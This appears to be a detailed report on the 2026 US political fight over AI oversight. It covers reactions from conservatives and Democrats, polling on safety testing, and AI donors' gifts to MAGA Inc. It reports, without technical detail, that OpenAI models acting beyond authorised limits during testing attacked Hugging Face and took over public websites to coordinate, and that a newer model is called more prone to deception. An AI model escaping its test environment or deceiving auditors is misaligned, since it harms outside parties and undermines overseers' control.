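AI companies often put their data centres in rural areas, where they use a great deal of water and electricity and create few permanent jobs. Bannon said on his podcast in June that AI might be the "number one issue" in the country outside Washington. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at UCLA, told AFP that data centres were stirring up a feeling of siege among rural people who already felt ignored. Trump won 69% of the rural vote in 2024, up from 59% in 2016, so he has a lot of support to lose there. But Mullin saw only the roots of a backlash, and AFP found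 that Trump's support for AI had not yet alienated his most enthusiastic backers.

These concerns do not all lead to the same policy. Testing whether a model can hack a power grid would not help a town that objects to a data centre or a parent worried about chatbots. But the critics share a belief that a few rich companies are making decisions that affect everyone, which may be why the charge of excessive influence appealed to people with such different complaints.

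### Other Republicans and the July incidents

Few prominent conservatives besides Bannon and Kremer appear to have publicly linked the break-ins to the industry's influence over Trump. Several others acted on the incidents without making that accusation. Steve Marshall in Alabama and Josh Hawley in the Senate directed their inquiries at OpenAI. Hawley had been warning about AI's effects on children, jobs and safety since at least December 2025.

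A letter to Trump on 30 July from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups took a different approach. Steinhauser signed this one too, as did Sam Hammond, the policy expert who later requested the review framework under freedom-of-information law. The signers asked the administration to investigate the OpenAI incident with the help of independent auditors. They also wanted rules requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do, how they test them and what goes wrong. Such rules would address the July failures more directly than the Humans First letter had. The signers did not mention donations or appointments, and they credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently and thanked Trump for his "proactive work".

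People asking the president for an investigation have an obvious reason not to accuse him of being captured by the technology industry, so their silence is weak evidence about what they believed. But it left very few people on the right making that accusation publicly.

Republican resistance to the industry's agenda was broader on state laws. In 2025 Congress considered temporarily barring states from regulating AI. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the measure and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The vote shows that the industry's influence in Congress had limits, but Republicans who opposed the measure did not necessarily share Bannon's view of the White House. A governor, for example, could oppose it simply to protect the state's powers.

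### What the polls found

The critics say that Republican voters agree with them, and polls largely support this claim on testing. In a survey of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 May, 79% favoured government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87% favoured a government power to block models that pose a national security threat. Kahn reported these results without a sample size. The wording of the second question probably raised the 87% figure, because respondents had to assume that the model was a threat, whereas in practice officials and companies would argue about whether it was.

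A poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republican voters a choice closer to the one Trump faced. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing by companies, and 12% release without prior testing. Trump chose a voluntary scheme less than three weeks later. The sponsor had presented the results as support for him, with Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* describing "strong voter alignment" with the president's statements on safeguards.

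The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* covers voters of all parties. It found that 88% wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% wanted them evaluated for their effect on children and families. Supporters of White House safety procedures outnumbered opponents by 20 to 1.

All three sponsors want more regulation, and two of them employed people who signed the Humans First letter. Sponsors choose the questions, which can affect the results, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested how much the question matters by putting eight versions of a question about federal oversight to 1,007 likely voters. The institute also favours oversight. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The lowest figure was for national security testing of the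 most capable models, which is close to what the critics were asking for. Even on that version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two.

University researchers have found more ambivalence. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 about requiring government tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or health care. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The researchers concluded that the public was wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

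Majority support for testing therefore looks solid, although its size depends on how the question is worded. But voters who support testing may not agree with Bannon about why the administration held back. The two surveys of Republicans came out in May, before the break-ins, so they cannot show how the incidents affected opinion.

### The dispute over who is behind Humans First

Some of Trump's allies say Humans First is itself a product of rich people's influence. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced the group to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit focused on catastrophic AI risks. It reported that the early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and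 careers. Many of them consider advanced AI a grave danger.

Humans First began as a cross-party group. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall that brought together Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She said the cross-party version had been a good idea in theory, but left and right use different language and work in completely different ways.

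Critics doubted that the change was sincere. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put effective altruists' spending at $5.9 billion over six years, although this total included left-of-centre causes and grants to non-profits as well as lobbying. The group accused the movement of hiring a few Republican lobbyists as cover while its staff, donors and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, argued that Humans First was packaging a regulatory programme for conservatives. He wrote that nobody can change the ideology of an authentic movement, "but you can change the wrapper on ...". "Astroturf" is the political term for a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but is controlled by its funders.

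Kremer rejected the charge. She said that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had already separated from the center when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". She said she was raising funds herself and was "not for sale". She added that many people had taken money from large AI companies and would not dare to speak out.

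Kremer accepts that Humans First came out of the center. The Examiner did not make clear whether Open Philanthropy's early money went to Humans First or to the center, but Kremer answered as though it went to the center. Showing that the group is a front would require evidence that its old backers still fund or direct it, and the Examiner reported none. Even if the group had undisclosed backers, it could still be right that AI companies have too much influence in the White House.

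The group's later programme fits Kremer's description fairly well. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many people who worry about AI risk favour export controls, but visa restrictions are more typical of Trump's movement.

By September the administration was making a similar attack on its critics. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy in a series of online posts promoting AI, including one from a Defense Department account.

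### The conservative case for light regulation

David Sacks, who no longer held a government post, set out the main objections in May when he argued against an earlier version of Trump's order. Kahn, citing Politico, reported that Sacks feared voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make the testing compulsory. Sacks also believed that federal regulation would hurt American companies, delay AI's benefits and help China catch up.

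His fear of informal licensing was reasonable, given the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. Adam Thierer later made much the same complaint about the review framework. A conservative who dislikes arbitrary government power can object both to mandatory approval and to a voluntary scheme that companies are afraid to refuse.

In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into regulation, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He supported some guardrails but thought companies should be responsible for policing safety. He was mainly arguing against a moratorium on development, which Humans First had not asked for. Mandatory approval could delay a release, but whether America lost its lead would depend on how long the tests took and how often officials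 refused approval. Watching a model closely during a hacking test might have stopped the July incidents, and it seems unlikely to give China much of an advantage.

Some defenders of light regulation thought that Trump was resisting the AI industry's leaders, not serving them as critics claimed. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, citing the attack on Hugging Face as one of two main reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Trump dismissed the fears of catastrophe as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules. In a Washington Examiner column, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Doescher (2026) accused Democrats of following the heads of the AI companies in lockstep. The episode complicates the idea that Trump simply did what AI executives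 wanted, though investors and other companies still had an interest in light regulation.

### Bannon and Sanders

On 15 September Bannon spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, directly after Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. He praised Sanders for "summarizing the risk" and said the two had quite different opinions of Trump but were trying to rise above partisanship. The other speakers included religious leaders and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

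Bannon and Sanders both attacked the power of AI billionaires. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," Bannon said (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He was unimpressed by the executives' new calls for caution and said the companies wanted to "socialize all the risk", including through possible bailouts, and keep the profits for themselves (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Sanders called the executives' promises to slow down a start, but not enough.

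Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, and he was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first and regulate at home afterwards. He answered the fear of losing the race by arguing that if China could not use American technology, the United States could adopt some rules without falling behind. The plan's weakness is that Chinese companies already make capable models, including the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack.

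Sanders also wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred executive action by Trump. Bannon said legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" because the technology and its dangers were complicated. He was probably right about the delay, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. But executive action would depend on White House staff he considered too close to the companies, and on a president who had called the danger a hoax the day before.

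## What did Democratic lawmakers say?

Ron Wyden and Gregorio Casar, the two Democrats in Reuters' article, connected Trump's response to the hacking incidents with his ties to the billionaires behind AI companies. Wyden said that Trump regarded the billionaires as allies, while Casar said that Trump had taken their money. The White House and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and Anthropic declined to comment.

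### Wyden's statement

Wyden said Trump had been "AWOL" (absent without leave) "because he thinks the billionaire owners of AI companies are on his side". No public record can settle whether Trump believes this. The nearest thing to evidence is his remark on 29 July that he knew many of the people he would be regulating. "AWOL" is also too strong for an administration that had just finished its review framework.

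Wyden then said that Trump and his Republican allies were focused on blocking state AI laws instead of fixing the problems. The administration had tried to persuade Congress to curb state regulation, and Trump signed an order with the same aim in 2025. The House had also passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it, so "Republican allies" fits the House majority better than the party's senators or governors. The state laws did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so leaving them alone would not have helped with it.

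Wyden also accused Trump and his allies of "knocking down the basic protections" that companies like Anthropic had placed on the use of their models. He was referring to Anthropic's dispute with the military. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Defense Department had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems, and the administration then designated the company a supply chain risk. But those protections limited what a customer could do with Claude and were unrelated to keeping a model inside a test environment.

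The punishment of Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with Wyden's account of Trump's motive. Wyden could reply that Trump rewards owners who cooperate and punishes those who don't, but that charge of favouritism would not explain why the administration did so little about Anthropic's break-ins.

### Casar's post

Casar posted on X on Monday 3 August, three days before the Reuters article appeared. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the post the day before the White House's meeting with AI companies. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House Democrats.

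Casar wrote that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires." AI executives and investors did give many millions to support Trump, but much of it went to the super PAC MAGA Inc. rather than to him, so "took" is imprecise. Casar went further, calling Trump "too busy cashing in" to protect jobs or national security. That suggests personal profit, and Common Dreams read it that way, noting that AI companies had also given to Trump's planned $600 million ballroom. Such donations may buy goodwill, but they do not show that Trump was profiting personally or that he neglected the incidents as a result.

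Casar also complained of a "voluntary" review "that no one has seen". The review was voluntary, and the public had not seen the framework, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted edits to a draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026). Several industry sources told CNN that they had seen no details of the draft by 31 July, Common Dreams reported. Casar would have better supported the charge of excessive closeness by saying, accurately, that three leading companies had seen a draft while the public and much of the industry had not.

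Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected to the voluntary design, saying any AI company could "totally ignore it". He accused the administration of letting the industry "run wild".

### Letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

A week after his post, Casar led a formal inquiry that did not mention the money. He, Doris Matsui of California and 27 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman a letter, which Representative Casar's office (2026) released on 10 August. They asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the Hugging Face attack and answer 23 questions by 24 August, including how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted beyond its authorised limits and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also called for congressional hearings and federal guardrails.

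In one question, House Democrats asked OpenAI whether the model it was reportedly about to preview at the White House, its most powerful, came from the same family as the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. None of their questions concerned donations, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. The group wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei the same day, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

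OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and pointed Casar to its own report, its Black Hat presentation and the METR investigation. Casar called this insufficient in a second letter, dated 2 September (Representative Casar's office, 2026). He said that six days of supervised access for investigators the company had picked was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also noted that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, before the warning of 5 July, and that testing had continued after each. He gave the company until 15 September to answer in full.

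The lawmakers had asked OpenAI whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency. OpenAI named none in its reply, which was one of the omissions Casar listed. This omission also bears on the administration, whose officials had no power to require such a report, whatever their relations with the company.

Other Democrats also focused on OpenAI's conduct. In their letter of 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats requested a briefing and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Altman on 9 September, after news that agents had taken over public websites to coordinate. He said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to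 deception (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He set a deadline of 24 September, according to TechSpot, which also reported that the Republican Josh Hawley had sent Altman 16 questions due a week later.

### The five senators who wanted clearer rules

On 3 August, the day of Casar's post, five Democratic senators criticized the administration on different grounds in a letter to six senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the White House chief of staff. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the letter, and Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly signed it. They cited the Hugging Face attack and wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge" (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Most of the letter was about occasions when they thought the government had intervened badly.

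The lawmakers' main example was the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The department had cited a security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions after eighteen days of private negotiation.

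The senators feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They cited the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist, which had roughly doubled after the June order, but did not show that the order caused the rise. They also noted that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model during its investigation, and suggested that American companies might be "overcorrecting" in response to opaque government demands. That is possible, but companies have their own reasons for blocking requests that look like hacking.

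The senators asked for an answer within 30 days on who decides that a model is dangerous, by what standard and under what law, and how a company can appeal. In the longer term, they wanted Congress to set up a public framework by statute. They didn't mention donations or appointments. In a statement accompanying the letter, Gillibrand called current policy "a disaster" and blamed an unfocused approach and "constantly changing dictates" (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). None of the offices that received the letter immediately answered CyberScoop's request for comment, according to *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*.

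This is hard to reconcile with Wyden's portrayal of the president as absent. The senators described the administration as sometimes too passive and sometimes too forceful.

### Warren and the charge of industry influence

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts came closest to making the accusation of influence part of an official inquiry. She had criticised the administration's AI policy before anyone knew about the break-ins. On 8 June she asked the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee to call Trump officials to a second hearing on AI. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026), she thought the administration was not dealing adequately with the threats AI posed to the public.

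On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Warren accused AI companies of using trade agreements to win limits on regulation that Congress had not granted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*, explained that several recent American agreements forbid the partner country to discriminate against US digital services. A company could invoke such a clause against a foreign rule it disliked. This kind of influence would leave written evidence, because the agreements' texts can be compared with what the companies asked for. Warren's accusation concerned regulation in general, not the break-ins.

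In October, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to administration officials about the industry's influence on the still-unpublished review framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Warren's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, quotes the charge that the administration was "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs" instead of addressing safety and security risks. The framework is a better test of that charge than Trump's friendships, because the drafts and the companies' edits would show what the industry asked for and what it got if officials released them.

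### How the Democratic and conservative cases differ

Wyden and Bannon both thought the companies had too much influence over the White House, but only Wyden defended one of them, Anthropic. Four of the five senators who signed the August letter had also taken up Anthropic's dispute with the military in March, when they and two colleagues questioned six AI companies about their dealings with the Defense Department. At the time, Gillibrand criticized a "reckless push to strip away safeguards and punish companies that insist on basic guardrails", according to her office. Bannon and Kremer did not defend Anthropic in the remarks Reuters quoted. Bannon's principle that companies should not be in control could even count against Anthropic, which was telling an elected government how it could use the company's product.

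Wyden raised state laws in his complaint, which Bannon and Kremer did not mention to Reuters. Semafor reported that Lieu told reporters states would have to act until Congress could. The Humans First letter had instead asked the president for an executive order. The difference is more of emphasis than of principle, since many Republicans had also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

Humans First and Gillibrand's group disagreed more sharply over what a regulator should do. Humans First wanted to require official approval for dangerous models before release. Gillibrand's group wanted published standards and protections for companies against arbitrary decisions, which was closer to what free-market critics of the framework had requested. Semafor reported that two of those critics on the right, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, joined the left-leaning consumer groups Free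 Press and Public Citizen in a letter about the framework's secrecy.

Legal liability also had support from both parties. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reported that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The following week, Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted a civilian agency to run the model reviews, published a bill focused on liability. Unlike approval before release, liability would cover accidents in a company's own tests.

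### Democrats' own ties to the industry

An obvious reply to Wyden and Casar is that Democrats also benefit from AI money. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI executives and investors, set out to support candidates of both parties who favour light regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* that one of the network's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, came from Republican politics.

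The network was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which Schiff won. It also helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency. Schiff later signed the August letter criticising the administration. The spending against Porter does not show that Schiff owed the industry anything, and the same caution about inferring motives from money applies equally to criticism of Trump's donors.

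Advocacy groups had already complained to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, in January 2026 that the leaders of the party's new AI commission had deep ties to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Lieu, one of the co-chairs, later attacked the voluntary review, and another, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, signed Casar's letter to OpenAI. Any ties they had to the industry did not keep them quiet, although criticising it is easier for a party that doesn't run the executive branch.

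This weakens the suggestion that a change of party would solve the problem, but it doesn't refute the charge against Trump, since both parties could be under the industry's influence.

Democrats also disagreed on what should replace Trump's policy. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described proposals ranging from a federal standards agency that could shut down models in an emergency, favoured by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, to a ban on superintelligence, sought by Casar and Bernie Sanders. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington wanted constant oversight by government and independent experts.

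Democrats disagreed most directly about pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Wyden had accused Republicans of blocking state AI laws, but by October Trahan was co-sponsoring a federal AI bill with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, that would override some state rules. Many Democrats considered the bill unacceptable for that reason, and party leaders resented that Trahan had bypassed them.

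## How much money did AI executives and investors give?

Most of the $300 million that Reuters attributed to technology companies and their executives came from Elon Musk. Rozen and Alper reported that he spent more than $250 million helping Trump win in 2024. Known gifts to MAGA Inc. from people and companies with some stake in AI total about $58 million, including $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna.

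Some of the same people gave another $75 million to Leading the Future. That network supports candidates of both parties, so its money doesn't belong in Trump's total.

Both groups have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign-finance law. Trump's inaugural committee had to do the same, although it spent its money on ceremonies rather than an election. Nobody has to report gifts for the White House ballroom to the FEC, so those gifts are much harder to add up.

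### The gifts and their dates

MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) covers the first half of 2025 and gives a date for each donation. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* and Schouten's *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace* (2026) identify the main technology donors in the filings for the second half of 2025. The main accounts of donations to Leading the Future are two Bloomberg Law articles, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) and, three months later, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

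| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | over $250 million | 2024 | Efforts to elect Trump | Rozen and Alper |
| Tools for Humanity | $5 million | 14 January 2025 | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | $1 million | 14 January 2025 | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| Asha Jadeja | $100,000 | 15 January 2025 | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| Marc Andreessen | $3 million | 3 February and 31 March 2025 | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
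| Ben Horowitz | $3 million | 4 February and 31 March 2025 | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| Elon Musk | $5 million | 27 June 2025 | MAGA Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | September 2025 | MAGA Inc. | Schouten |
| Asha Jadeja | $5 million | Autumn 2025 | MAGA Inc. | NOTUS |
| Stephen Schwarzman | $5 million | December 2025 | MAGA Inc. | Schouten |
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | about $6 million | After June 2025 | MAGA Inc. | Rozen and Alper |
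| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Autumn 2025 | Leading the Future | NOTUS |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million | 2025 | Leading the Future | Bloomberg Law |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million | By April 2026 | Leading the Future | Bloomberg Law |
| Stephen Schwarzman | not public | By January 2026 | White House ballroom | Schouten |

Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. According to Rozen and Alper, the firm and its founders have given MAGA Inc. a combined $12 million since the inauguration. The founders had given $6 million by the end of June 2025, so the rest came later.

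Tools for Humanity, a company that scans people's eyes to prove they are human, gave $5 million six days before Trump took office, as much as Musk gave later that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company, but press accounts of the AI donors usually leave it out. The filing names the company and not Altman, so this was a corporate gift and doesn't show what he personally wanted.

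Musk gave his $5 million a few weeks after he and Trump had fallen out in public, NOTUS noted at the time. In total, he gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025, the most of any individual whose donations are public.

None of these gifts came from Anthropic or its executives. Donors with an interest in OpenAI gave $42 million of the $58 million that went to MAGA Inc., if Altman's company Tools for Humanity is counted alongside the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz.

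### What the $300 million includes

Reuters did not publish the list behind its total, but the gifts named in the article add up to roughly that amount, $302 million. Musk spent at least $250 million in 2024 and gave at least $5 million more separately. The Brockmans gave $25 million, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $12 million, and Jadeja and Schwarzman gave at least $5 million each. Musk accounts for about five-sixths of the sum, and the other donors account for $47 million.

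Whether to count Musk as an AI donor is a matter of judgement. He founded an AI company, xAI, but in 2024 he also ran a rocket company and a carmaker and owned a social network, all of which had business with the government or complaints about it. He made his big contribution before Trump returned to office and nearly two years before the break-ins. He also doesn't fit well with the critics' picture of an opponent of caution, because in September 2026 he endorsed the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down the most advanced systems. His money certainly gave Trump reason to be grateful, but it is much less clear that Musk used that gratitude to keep AI unregulated.

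Schwarzman is harder to classify as an AI donor. He runs Blackstone, an investment firm with holdings in many industries. Reuters included him because Blackstone invests in AI infrastructure, such as a cloud-computing venture with Google, but by that standard much of Wall Street would count as AI money by 2026. Schouten called him a Republican mega-donor, which may be the better description.

Reuters described Jadeja as a Google investor. MAGA Inc.'s entry for her January 2025 gift lists her as retired, and the reasons she has given for supporting Trump are unrelated to AI.

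Excluding Musk, Schwarzman and Jadeja, Reuters' list totals $37 million, all from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. These donations best support the critics' case, because the donors had a large and direct financial interest in how the government treats AI companies, and OpenAI in particular.

Reuters' list also omits gifts from Tools for Humanity and from AMD, which makes AI chips. The filings don't always show where money originally came from, either. In June 2025 another political group, Securing American Greatness, gave $13.75 million to MAGA Inc., and the filing lists only the group's name. Its donors may or may not include some from the AI industry.

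Known AI money in MAGA Inc. totals $37 million on a strict count and $58 million on a generous one. Both are large sums but far below $300 million. That larger figure is mostly Musk's spending on the 2024 election, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

### How much of MAGA Inc.'s income came from AI

MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December 2025, and the Brockmans gave $25 million of it, just under a quarter. Foris DAX, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million, according to Singh (2026), in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*. Singh described the three gifts as nearly half of the total, but they add up to $56 million, which is more than half, as Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump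 War Chest* (2026) reported.

The share is smaller over longer periods. MAGA Inc. raised $289 million in all of 2025, and the Brockmans gave less than 9% of it. By the generous count, all the AI donors together gave 18% to 20%, depending on when the later Andreessen Horowitz money arrived.

MAGA Inc. started two days after the 2024 election and took in $23.85 million by the end of that year, according to Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See*. It raised a further $170.3 million in 2026, up to 23 November. Its total income since the election was about $483 million, of which the known AI gifts make up 12% on the generous count and 8% on the strict one. These percentages are minimums because any unidentified AI gifts would raise them.

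Donors in other industries gave on the same scale. Foris DAX had given $30 million by early 2026, compared with the Brockmans' $25 million. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its executive chairman, Kelcy Warren, gave $12.5 million each in February 2025, together matching the Brockmans. Jeff Yass, a major investor in TikTok's parent company, gave $15 million in the first half of 2025. According to NOTUS, the Brennan Center for Justice found that 96% of MAGA Inc.'s 2025 income came from gifts of $1 million or more.

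Crosby and Sims (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, argue that MAGA Inc. has repeatedly received large sums from companies and individuals who wanted favourable treatment from the administration or had just received it. If they are right, AI donors were doing what donors from other industries did. That makes it harder to argue that the AI industry had bought special favour with Trump, but it does not ease the concern that large donors get a better hearing.

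### MAGA Inc.'s money in 2026

MAGA Inc. began 2026 with $304.4 million. By 31 July it had raised another $111.6 million and had $403.5 million left, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for July. Singh (2026) reported on 20 July, in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc builds stockpile of more than $400 million*, that the balance had already passed $400 million. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack the next day.

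MAGA Inc. listed no AI company, executive or investor among its donors for July, when both companies disclosed the break-ins and the White House was working out its response. GEO Reentry Services, part of the private prison company GEO Group, gave $1.4 million in two payments. The sugar producer Florida Crystals gave $1 million, and a bank paid $609,000 in interest. But Wyden, Casar and the others were complaining about gifts made the year before, and we can learn little from the July list about the effect of those gifts.

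MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for February also shows no AI donors. HealthEquity, a company that manages health savings accounts, gave $1 million, and interest made up nearly all the rest. But February and July together brought in only $4.5 million of the year's $170.3 million, so their lack of AI donors proves very little about 2026 as a whole.

MAGA Inc. received about $100 million from March to June. Rozen and Alper, writing after it had reported those donations, dated the gifts from the Brockmans, Musk, Jadeja and Schwarzman to 2025 and named no new AI donor. *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a PaidForPolitics page based on FEC data, lists Foris DAX and the casino owner Miriam Adelson as the biggest donors. A new AI gift as large as the Brockmans' therefore seems unlikely, at least before August, but a gift of $1 million or $2 million would be easy to overlook.

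MAGA Inc. spent little until the autumn. By the end of July it had spent only $12.5 million that year, and then it spent about $459 million in under four months. It had $3.5 million left on 23 November, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the weeks around the election.

Most of that money went to other political committees. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) found that $265 million went to No Going Back PAC, which Trump's allies had formed in September, and about $61.5 million to Safety & Affordability PAC. The two transfers make up more than two-thirds of what MAGA Inc. spent in 2026. They also make an individual donor's money very difficult to trace, because MAGA Inc. pooled the gifts and the receiving committees then spent them under different names.

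MAGA Inc. spent $44.1 million directly supporting or opposing candidates for Congress, all of it to help Republicans, according to PaidForPolitics. It spent the largest part, $30.1 million, against James Talarico, a Democrat who still won a Senate seat in Texas. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and their largest House majority since 1990, according to Greenwood. Donors who hoped to keep Congress Republican did not get that result, though they may still have had Trump's goodwill.

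### Whether a gift to MAGA Inc. is a gift to Trump

A super PAC may not coordinate its spending with candidates, so a donation to MAGA Inc. is not legally a donation to Trump. But Trump told reporters shortly before the midterms, "This is my money that I control." When an interviewer referred to his allies controlling MAGA Inc., he answered that he controlled it himself.

The Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that seeks stricter enforcement of election law, cited both remarks in a complaint to the FEC in September. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a rule more than twenty years old that bars federal officeholders from directing or spending "soft money", which is money raised outside the federal limits on who can give and how much. Nearly all of MAGA Inc.'s money is of this kind. MAGA Inc. is technically a hybrid committee with two accounts. The account that could make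 limited gifts to candidates was empty, and the other, which works as a super PAC, held just over $400 million.

The complaint is only an allegation, and Trump, who habitually claims credit, may have been boasting. But if he does decide how the committee spends its money, Gregorio Casar's charge that he "took millions from AI billionaires" is fairer than it first looks.

Trump's remarks don't support Casar's other claim, that Trump was "cashing in", because controlling campaign money is not the same as profiting personally. The clearest personal benefit in the early filings is small. NOTUS reported that MAGA Inc., which raised $177 million in the first half of 2025, spent about $60,000 in that period at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club and his golf club in Virginia.

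### Leading the Future

Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $50.8 million in 2025, the network's first year, almost all of it from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together.

The network's backers were especially worried about state laws. Companies say a growing number of different state rules would slow their work. Leading the Future began 2026 with $49.6 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz added $25 million in the spring.

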